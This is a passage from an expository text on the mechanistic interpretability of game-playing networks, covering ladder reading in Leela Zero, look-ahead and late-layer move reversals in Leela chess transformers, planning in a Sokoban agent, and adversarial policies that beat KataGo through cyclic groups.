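$$\text{effect} = \frac{\log p_{\text{patched}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}{\log p_{\text{blocked}} - \log p_{\text{clear}}}$$

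so that 0 means no change and 100% means that the network treats the clear ladder as blocked.

Most of the effect came from a single channel, the grid of activations that one filter produces. Copying channel 118 in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, lowering the typical probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next best channel had an effect of 15.7%. Information can travel only two lines per block, so in Du's example the blocking stone could not influence the ladder move until about the fourth block. The network therefore detects the stone almost as early as its filters allow.

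Channel 118 seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and later blocks use this if there is a ladder. The channel does not detect the ladder itself. When Du moved one of the attacker's stones so that there was no longer a ladder, the policy changed completely, but the channel stayed almost the same. It covers only one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three appear to have similar channels.

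How the channel gets its information is less clear. Du traced the information to 154 combinations of block and channel, but together these reproduced only about 40% of the channel's effect. After the first five blocks, the computation spreads over much of the network. The boards were also simple, with one blocking stone and ladders of two starting lengths, because the network judged shorter and longer ladders much less reliably. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games because players seldom play them out.

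Du also used the network's weights to predict a mistake. A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and Leela Zero uses the top edge of its activation grids to store information about passing. The weights implied that certain moves near the bottom of the board would wrongly add to the score for passing. Du built a board with such moves and tested it in all four rotations, which are equivalent under the rules. The network gave passing two to three times the probability in the orientation Du had predicted.

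Attention makes ladders easier for a network to read because it can connect distant points in one step. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two ten-block networks, one purely convolutional and one with three transformer blocks, on a million games by strong human players. They trained a probe on each network to predict whether the defender would escape a ladder, using equal numbers of successes and failures. The probe was right 59.2% of the time on the convolutional network and 80.0% on the one with transformer blocks. Uncertain answers counted as wrong, so guessing would have scored no more than 50%.

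## Does the network look ahead without a search?

Leela Zero's network evaluates a ladder in a single pass, although the outcome depends on a chase that may last many moves. It may do this using a very large number of stored responses to patterns on the current board. Or its layers may look ahead, computing what would happen after particular future moves and using the result to choose the current move.

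A network's playing strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a large transformer that learned to reproduce a conventional chess engine's evaluations of moves. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, it reached grandmaster-level strength without search, so a single pass through the network can replace much of what a search contributes. But the engine that supplied the training data did search, and a network could learn to predict the results with or without looking ahead itself. The same is true of Leela's transformer BT4, which learned to imitate the visit counts of recorded searches, as *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out.

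The two explanations differ in what should happen inside the network. If the network looks ahead, its activations should contain information about specific future moves, its choice of move should depend on that information, and it should have a way to pass the information to that choice. Probes had found information about checkmate threats in AlphaZero's activations, but nobody had tested whether its moves depended on this information.

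### Puzzles that a weaker network fails

Jenner and colleagues looked for all of this in a 15-layer Leela transformer, using its outputs without any search. They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. In their terms, the first move of a line is the player's, the second is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's next move. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

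1. A much weaker convolutional network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of at most 10%. This removed puzzles that simple responses can solve.
2. Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, so the team knew which line to look for.
3. The weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the line had one obvious continuation.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. Activation patching also required a slightly altered version of each position, so the team generated a few hundred candidates per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. A candidate had to reduce Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10% while lowering the weaker network's log odds for that move by no more than 0.2, where a move with probability $p$ has log odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Of the candidates that passed, the team chose the one that changed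 the weaker network's move probabilities least.

### One sacrifice, three tests

In the knight sacrifice on g6, a pawn captures the knight, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate along the h-file. The altered position differs from the original at h6, which is on that file.

In the patching test, the team replaced the activations of one square in one layer at a time. In an early layer, h6 had the largest effect, as expected, since the inputs differ only there. In a late layer, the largest effect came from g6, where the policy head reads the knight move's score. In the middle layers, h4 had a notably large effect, although it is empty and no piece will reach it until the third move.

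The same pattern held across the puzzles. In layer 10, patching the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding that square, the first move's landing square and the altered square, even the most influential of the remaining 61 squares in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%. The opponent's landing square was not similarly important when it differed from the player's. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the replies may have been too obvious, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

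The second test looked for the route by which information moves from h4 to g6. The team patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In the example, the relevant weight controls how much information g6 receives from h4. Across all puzzles, the corresponding weight, which connects the first move's landing square to the third's, was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights 29.8% of the time. Setting it to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would turn a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had much less effect. In most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so it can't be the only route.

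Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece moves. The team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, and suspected that they help to compute the consequences of a future move. For example, a rook that has moved to h4 attacks along the h-file, so rook heads would have to carry information out of h4. To test this, the team took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked the information leaving that move's landing square, except to the piece's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move itself. In puzzles whose lines continue beyond the third move, the only ones used, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or a random square, had little effect.

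For the third test, the team trained a probe to find the third move's landing square $t_3$ from the first move's landing square $t_1$:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(\mathbf{h}_y^\top U^\top V\,\mathbf{h}_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}_y$ is the activations on square $y$, and the matrices $U$ and $V$ and the constant $c$ are learned in training. The formula is modeled on the query–key product of an attention head. In the example, the probe receives g6 and should pick h4 from the 64 squares. A second probe of the same form then receives h4 and should pick d4, where the rook starts its move.

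After layer 12, the probe found the third move's landing square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% on a copy of the network with random weights. The score could be this high only because each puzzle has a single best line that Leela finds. Patching and ablation experiments also show that the network's choice depends on information at the square the probe identifies.

In the final version of the paper, Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions using the value head's probability of winning and got similar results. They also split the puzzles by whether the first two moves land on the same square. The moves do so in 83% of the puzzles, compared with 47% of the unfiltered collection, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%, where zeroing the one weight in L12H12 did less than zeroing all the others, so the best evidence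 concerns sacrifices.

### Longer lines and alternative lines

Diogo Cruz studied the same network further in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, adding about 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, in which the seventh move is the player's fourth. Cruz grouped the puzzles by which moves land on the same square.

Patching the fifth move's landing square had a noticeable effect in most groups. The effect was strongest when the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move and the fifth move landed on a different square. It was weakest when the fifth move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. Patching the third move's square affected the groups in the same order. For the seventh move the effect was small, and a probe found its square only slightly more often than on a random network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the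 network's limit. The probes were less accurate on the fourth move, which is the opponent's, than on the player's fifth.

L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move's square and, in some groups, from the seventh's. It tends to respond to the same arrangement of landing squares wherever it occurs in the line. The head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't.

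To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions with two plausible plans and found 609. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the expected reply and follow-up in each line at least 70%. The player's four moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the recorded best line could not end in checkmate.

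Patching the landing square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move. The two first moves share most of the probability, so weakening one usually strengthens the other. The result is evidence that the network represents both lines and that each supports its own first move, but it doesn't show a step that compares them. L12H12 carried information within each line but not between the two. The effects were modest, and the four groups Cruz plots contained only 36 to 111 puzzles each.

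*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, a feature-level study of BT4, describes a similar route in this larger Leela network. In one position, the opponent threatens checkmate on h7. One attention feature brings information to h7 that a knight could defend the square. A later feature carries this information from h7 to the square where the knight has to go first. The team also traced a knight sacrifice on g6 that leads to mate in two, and presented this as support for Jenner and colleagues' findings.

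### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The evidence is clearer in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced a general recurrent network for such tasks, which keeps some of its activations from one action to the next. In the version that later researchers studied, three convolutional layers run three times before each action. The network learns only from rewards, for actions such as placing boxes and finishing the level. It has no planning component or built-in model of the rules and, unlike Leela, never trains on the results of a search.

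In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) call an agent's behaviour planning only if the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained one probe to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, and another to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In the examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time, and some changed when a path turned out to be blocked.

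The team then edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way round, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short one. At the squares on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations, and they added a direction that pointed along the long route at its start. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used directions from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

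| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for five steps at the start of a level, and the decoded plans became better predictions of what it later did. During training, the agent's ability to solve more levels after such a pause developed together with its plan representations.

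Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested an agent of the same design on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance. When they edited the activations to send a box in a chosen direction, the agent pushed it that way in 49.3% of cases. It tended not to do so when the push would have left the box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the three alternative directions worked.

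Six extra thinking steps raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the agent without it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. The agent also gains thinking time by walking in a circle at the start of some levels without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The decoded plans were worse than usual when such a circle began and improved faster than usual during it. Forcing the agent to wait six steps before moving removed about 75% of the early circles.

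Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. Certain channels hold the plan directly: a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave it in the channel's direction. The computation runs as follows:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them.
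2. Other filters lengthen each piece, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. They favour straight lines and turn when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The same filters spread these back along the path, which erases it and allows an alternative to form.
4. If two paths leave a square in different directions, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

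Erasing what 59 of these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. When the team removed the connections through which two directions compete, both paths stayed active. When they made the path-lengthening filters 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They found the same kinds of filters in four other training runs.

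In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the agent does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. The later work shows that alternative paths do compete, but their activations do not measure length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because it connects a box to a target first, and the team used this to make the agent take the longer one.

Sokoban suits this kind of computation because a push affects only neighbouring squares. One small filter can therefore extend a path anywhere on the board, and the network can apply it again at every step. Leela chooses a move in one pass through 15 different layers, which may help explain why its look-ahead fades after a few moves, while the Sokoban agent's plans cover dozens of steps.

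### Is it look-ahead or a longer pattern?

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela on 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of those they started with, which they selected to make look-ahead likely. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and their results don't show how much of its strength depends on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues have since repeated the tests on puzzles that the network gets wrong. All the chess experiments used transformers from the Leela family, so it is unknown whether AlphaZero's convolutional network, or the transformer trained by Ruoss and colleagues, works similarly.

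A harder objection is that the interventions might give the same results if Leela had only stored patterns that span several moves. It could have learned, for example, that a knight sacrifice on g6 works when the king is in the corner, the pawn's capture opens the h-file and a rook can reach that file. To check this pattern, the network would still need an attention head to carry information about h4 to g6. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

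Some of the findings favour a general procedure over a store of separate patterns. Blocking the heads for one kind of piece did the most damage when a piece of that kind made the third move, and L12H12 responds to similar arrangements at different points in a line. Separate patterns would not need such shared parts. But the regularity has exceptions. In one group of five-move puzzles, L12H12 carried information mainly from the third move's square, although Cruz's rule predicted the fifth move's.

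The difference between the two explanations may also be a matter of degree. Leela is far from both extremes, which are storing every position separately and trying every move without any learned knowledge. The more it reuses the same steps for different pieces and positions, the closer it comes to calculation. Cruz suggests testing Leela on positions unlike those in its training, or under slightly changed rules, where stored patterns should help less. The Sokoban agent has passed a test of this kind on the larger board, but Jenner and colleagues could not give a comparable step-by-step account of how Leela computes its moves.

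Even if Leela looks ahead, it may not search. A search generates alternatives, evaluates them and chooses between them. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play per puzzle, and Cruz found signs of two lines but no step that compares them. In chess, a search must also check different replies by the opponent, since a sacrifice that works against one reply may fail against another. The puzzles in both studies had one obvious reply, so they barely test whether the network checks different replies.

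## Why does a network sometimes find the right move and play another?

Jenner and colleagues tested Leela for look-ahead on puzzles it solves. In some puzzles it fails, the right move ranks first partway through the computation, but another move ranks first by the end. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, August 2025) first reported these reversals. Its 2026 revision, retitled *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, adds the explanation that the last layers favour safe moves, sometimes so strongly that Leela plays one instead of a winning sacrifice.

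### Reading a move from every layer

The logit lens feeds the activations after a middle layer straight to the policy head, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a full set of move probabilities for that layer. It can work because each layer adds to a running total, so the activations keep roughly the same format throughout the network.

Leela needs an adapted version, because it rescales the running total after every step, whereas most current transformers leave it alone. If $\mathbf{h}$ stands for the activations and $g$ for what an attention or feed-forward step computes from them, the step outputs

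$$\text{Norm}\left(a\,\mathbf{h} + g(\mathbf{h})\right)$$

where $a$ is a constant and Norm gives each square's numbers a standard average and spread. To read a layer, Sandmann and colleagues set $g(\mathbf{h})$ to zero in all later steps but kept the rescaling. They did not train a separate decoder for each layer, as some versions of the lens do. Such a decoder learns to match the final output, which would hide the disagreements they wanted to study.

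They then had the readings play a tournament, each choosing its most probable move, and also entered them on Lichess against other bots. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 14 is the last:

| Move read after | Elo in the tournament | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 | 1,008 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 | 1,072 |
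| Layer 12 | 1,356 | 1,324 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 | 1,637 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 | 2,237 |

Playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5, hardly changes until layer 10, and then more than doubles. The plateau may understate what the middle layers contribute, because the policy head was trained on the last layer's activations and may miss information that earlier layers hold in another form.

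The ranking of moves also settles unevenly across the layers. Its correlation with the final ranking stays low until about layer 12. In the knight sacrifice on g6 that Jenner and colleagues studied, a rook move leads after layer 4 with a probability of 69.4%. The sacrifice takes the lead after layer 9 with only 14.7%, rises to 53.1% after layer 12, falls to 33.2%, and ends at 70.7%.

*When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* used the lens on Maia-3 too, to follow a fork's score through the layers. According to a discussion of *Watch a chess transformer think*, this score is roughly the sum of the separate scores for the fork's two threats. The network may therefore build a fork from two simpler threats instead of storing it as its own pattern.

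### Puzzles solved halfway

The full Leela network solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an earlier layer solves it but the final output does not. Their results imply that about 450 of the puzzles are forgotten, roughly two fifths of the network's failures, and that no layer solves the other failures.

For closer study they filtered the full Lichess collection much as Jenner and colleagues had. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50% once the earlier moves were on the board. This produced 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that passed the same filters and that Leela solves. Four of their examples show how large the reversals can be:

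| Winning move | Highest probability before the last layer | Final probability | Final first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen sacrifice, mate in two | 88.3% (layer 12) | 5.8% | Queen retreat, 37.0% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins the queen | 82.7% (layer 10) | 31.6% | King move, 53.0% |
| Rook sacrifice that wins material | 88.0% (layer 10) | 12.1% | Rook check, 40.4% |
| Pawn sacrifice that wins the queen | 41.9% (layer 13) | 11.2% | Queen move, 29.1% |

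In the third example, the network's preferred rook check turns a winning position into one that Stockfish evaluates as about level. In the first, the queen retreat leaves the network in a losing position.

Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, meaning the player's material drops below its starting level at some point in the winning line. The right move is a check in 76.9% of the puzzles and a capture in 77.9%. The network chooses a quiet move in 68.3%. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

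In some forgotten puzzles, an earlier layer may have ranked the right move first by luck. Only one of the fifteen earlier readings has to rank it first for a puzzle to count as forgotten. Early layers also favour captures, and most of the solutions are captures. In the mate in two, the queen's capture already leads after layer 0 with 45.7%, well before the layers in which look-ahead has a measurable effect. Its jump from 60.3% to 88.3% at layer 12 is more suggestive of look-ahead, because that layer contains L12H12, the attention head that carries information back from the player's next move.

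### Look-ahead is still at work

Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' three tests to find out whether look-ahead had failed in these puzzles. Of the forgotten puzzles, 5,597 were suitable for the patching test. In 85.9% of them, replacing the activations on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the right move further than 95% of replacements on random squares did. The probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

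They also cut the single link in L12H12 that connects the landing squares of the first and third moves. In the mate in two, this lowered the final probability of the queen sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. In 61.6% of the forgotten puzzles, cutting this link had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links together. Two of the other heads that *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* had identified behaved similarly, and two had no visible effect.

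These tests show that look-ahead contributes to the right move's probability, but not that it put the move in first place. To test this, the team took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link removed the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other links. Also cutting the matching link in a layer 13 head raised the figure to 44.4%. Information can take other routes, so the share of puzzles in which look-ahead put the move first may be higher. In the remaining puzzles, simpler features of the move, such as being a capture with check, could also have been enough to put it first.

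*Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* attributes Jenner and colleagues' results to learned patterns that span several moves. If so, the last layers override a learned pattern rather than a calculation, but why they override it still needs explaining.

Much of the reversal happens in the last feed-forward step. The right move leads in 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles after layer 13, and in 63.4% after the attention step of layer 14, just before that last step. After it, the right move leads in none of them, by definition.

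The value head also underrates the winning position before the right move is played. It gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. After the right move, its estimate for the forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%, and in 97.0% of cases it rates the resulting position above the one reached by the network's own choice. So a middle layer can rank the winning move first even when the full network doesn't evaluate the position as won.

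### A late shift towards safe play

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues tested whether its later layers favour safety in general. They used terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, as McGrath and colleagues had, but did not probe for them in the activations. Instead, they measured how each layer's preferred moves would change the terms. For layer $\ell$ and concept $c$, the concept preference is

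$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[c(s_m) - c(s)\right]$$

where $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the lens gives move $m$ at that layer, and $s_m$ is the position after the move. Suppose one move improves the player's king safety by 10 points and another reduces it by 20. A layer that gives them 70% and 30% has a preference of $7 - 6 = 1$. If the next layer gives them 90% and 10%, its preference is $9 - 2 = 7$.

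The team computed this for 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, so the result doesn't depend on puzzles. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. In the late layers this preference weakens, while the preference for protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats grows.

To test whether the shift causes the reversals, they steered the network against it. For each concept and layer, they worked out which small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for the concept. Averaged over ordinary positions and scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $\mathbf{u}$. They then changed the activations on all 64 squares:

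$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \mathbf{u}$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average length of a square's activation vector at that layer. The strongest effect came from making the network care less about the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with $\alpha = -0.5$. That is a large push, half as long as a typical activation vector.

It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved. The gain remained when the team chose the strength on half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, over 200 random splits. Random directions tested in the same way did much worse. With the same setting, the network also solved 71.7% of the large forgotten set, after the team removed 53 puzzles that the two sets shared.

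In the general set, steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward sacrifices, so a push towards aggressive play should help with many of them whether or not the last layers had overridden a correct move. The support for the overriding explanation therefore comes from the difference between the two rates. The solve rate also can't show whether the steered network would play whole games better, since most positions in a game contain no winning sacrifice.

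A related concern is that "opponent's threats" might only measure whether a move is quiet. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues measured how well each of 31 concepts separates these forcing moves from others. Concepts that separate them better tend to be better at recovering forgotten puzzles when used for steering, with a correlation of 0.45. But three of the four safety concepts worked clearly better than this relation predicts. The fourth, the player's own king safety, did only slightly better than predicted and helped only in the last layers.

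Steering layer 2 towards exposing the opponent's king led the network to solve 92.1% of the general puzzles. In the forgotten puzzles that this recovered, the right move's probability stayed close to normal through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in its log odds arose in the last layer. The steering therefore seems to weaken the final override of the right move rather than strengthen that move in earlier layers.

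### What the training asks for

Leela's policy head learns to predict the visit counts of a search, so it would learn to favor quiet moves in these positions if the search favored them. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues searched every forgotten puzzle with the settings of the self-play run that had produced the network's training data. On average, 93.1% of the visits went to the right move, and it was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had occurred in training, the training target would have favored the sacrifice.

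They probably never did occur, and training minimises the average error over the positions that do. The team measured how far the policy was from the search's target, using the cross-entropy from the training loss:

| | Read after layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| Solved puzzles | 1.03 | 0.52 |
| Forgotten puzzles | 1.72 | 2.22 |

The last layer removes about as much error from a solved puzzle as it adds to a forgotten one. It therefore helps overall as long as positions like the solved puzzles are more common, and solved puzzles outnumber forgotten ones even in this difficult collection. This comparison is somewhat circular, because the puzzles were sorted by whether the final output is right, but the last layer also adds nearly 600 Elo in the tournament. In ordinary games, a move that gives up a queen is usually a blunder. Ranking such moves lower improves play on average, and self-play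 rarely produces the exceptions from which the network could learn when not to do so.

### How search repairs the choice

Leela normally plays with a search, which can recover the right move. The team gave the engine different search budgets, once with its normal policy and once with the policy read after layer 13:

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles, layer 13 policy | Solved puzzles, layer 13 policy |
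|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With the normal policy, the search solves nearly all the puzzles in the solved group at every budget. On the forgotten puzzles, the override mainly delays the solution. The right move still has a median prior of 15.9%, so the search tries it early. The value head then usually rates the position after the sacrifice as good, which raises the move's average value.

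This repair depends on the value head. In the 49 forgotten puzzles where the training search missed the solution, the value head mostly rated the position after the right move as losing. *Chess AI* describes an extreme case from an earlier version of Leela, which examined 60 million positions without finding a forced checkmate. The policy gave the right first move a probability of 7.4% and a capture 15.8%, and 92.5% of the search went to the capture. In the winning line, the side already behind in material made a further sacrifice, so the line looked bad until the search reached the checkmate.

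### How far the explanation reaches

Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in every other Leela network they examined, including smaller ones with 10 layers and ones from different stages of Leela's development. They ran the look-ahead and steering tests on only one network, so the cause could differ in others. All these networks also rescale their running total in the same way, and there is no Leela network with the more common design to compare them with. The team cites related findings in language models, where late layers replaced correct answers when the prompt included false examples.

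"Safety" is also the researchers' label for four of Stockfish's terms. These terms describe the position one move later, but the danger in a sacrifice may lie several moves ahead. Leela may also represent risk in ways that no Stockfish term matches. In the steering experiments, pushing against these terms often restores the right move. The experiments don't identify which neurons or weights in the last feed-forward step make that move less likely, or how the sacrifices the network plays differ from those it rejects.

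## Where do the learned patterns fail?

A search finds nearly all the winning sacrifices that Leela's last layers override, but Go programs have weaknesses that even a very long search does not fix. The best documented one involves cyclic groups, which are connected stones that form a closed loop around other stones. A program that plays like a beginner can beat KataGo by capturing a cyclic group.

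### Early signs

Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo, in the fourth game of their 2016 match, was an early sign of such weaknesses. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo's reply to Lee's move 78 was a mistake. The value network still estimated AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87, so AlphaGo's search relied on a badly wrong evaluation for several moves.

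*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) lists other weaknesses, mostly from discussions with KataGo's developer, David Wu. Go programs misread ladders even with thousands of visits per move. They sometimes miss that the opponent can capture a very large group on the next move. They also make mistakes in the Flying Dagger, a complicated corner sequence that requires unusual moves to avoid falling behind.

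Wu dealt with each of these by hand, adding ladders and liberty counts to the inputs of KataGo's network and many Flying Dagger variations to its training. Such remedies work only for weaknesses people already know about.

Wang and colleagues also built a position that a beginner could win. Black has several separate columns of stones and wins by connecting them all, which traps a large white group. If White plays between two columns, Black connects those two, and otherwise Black connects any other pair. When KataGo played both sides, Black lost 40% of the games. The team suggests that the position is hard because a single wrong reply anywhere in a long sequence loses the game.

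### An opponent that learns to beat one program

To find weaknesses that nobody knew about, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent, which they call an adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Its training differed from self-play in three ways:

1. Games. The adversary played against KataGo, whose weights never changed. Training used only the positions in which the adversary was to move.
2. Search. Whenever the adversary's tree search reached a position with KataGo to move, it drew the move from KataGo's own policy output. The search could therefore find moves that KataGo answers badly, even if a good player would refute them.
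3. Order of opponents. The adversary started from random weights and first met early, weak versions of KataGo. It then met later versions, and finally the strongest one with more and more search.

The team could run KataGo's network on any position, but the method made no use of its weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by inducing it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. In these games KataGo had surrounded most of the board, but some of the adversary's stones were still inside its area. Human players would agree that such stones are dead and remove them, but the computer rules used in these games leave them on the board, so KataGo gets no points for the empty area around them. KataGo had trained with these rules, yet after its last move it predicted a win by 134 points on average, when it was about to lose by 86.

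The team blocked this trick with a rule that forbids KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. Wang and colleagues repeated the whole training against the protected version, and the second adversary learned to capture cyclic groups:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
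| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo used the passing rule in the first two rows but not in the last two. The rule does not explain the losses, because the adversary still won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo played without it at 4,096 visits. The team estimates that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. The last row covers only 50 games, so the adversary's true winning rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

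Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but it did not produce a strong player. A novice on the team beat it. On the Go server KGS, it played over 2,300 games against the public and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. So novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat novices. Elo ratings put every player on a single scale, so they can't represent a circle like this.

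A replica of AlphaZero has weaknesses similar to KataGo's. Wang and colleagues report that an adversary developed by Timbers and colleagues (2022) won 90% of its games when the replica played without search, and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

### How KataGo loses a cyclic group

This simplified position shows a cyclic group in danger. B is a black stone, W a white one, and the star marks an empty point:

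```
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
W  B  W  W  W  W  *  B  W
W  B  B  B  B  B  B  B  W
.  W  W  W  W  W  W  W  .
```

Sixteen black stones form a loop around four white ones, and other white stones surround the loop. The starred point is the only liberty of both the loop and the four stones inside it. Black has to play there at once, which captures the four stones and gains enough room for two eyes. If White plays there first, White captures all sixteen black stones.

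In the adversary's games the loops are larger and looser, and the last chance to save them comes several moves before the capture. An expert on the team annotated one game in which KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances passed 90% before move 10 because the adversary opened badly. At move 20 the adversary began to build a square of four stones that looked dead in one quarter of the board. It played its other stones near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

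From move 74 it used the square as part of an encirclement. Over more than a hundred moves, the black stones around the square joined into a loop, and white stones closed in from outside. Until move 189, Black had simple moves that would have saved the group and won the game by a huge margin, but after that move the group could not escape.

KataGo's forecast of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. In some games it swings wildly first. The adversary's forecast changes much more gradually.

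Search should help, since the capture is only a few moves away. The expert picked ten positions in which KataGo had its last chance to win. KataGo's first choice was wrong in all ten with the original 1,600 visits, but right in eight with 500,000 visits.

However, the adversary then trained against versions of KataGo with more search, and its traps became deeper. In a sample of its wins against KataGo with ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture came 8.4 moves beforehand on average, compared with 6.4 in wins by an earlier adversary against KataGo with less search. The team also gave KataGo a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

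This is probably because the search relies on the same network that makes the error. The search is late to examine the moves that would save the group, and it scores a line as won if the line stops before the capture.

### Other programs and human players

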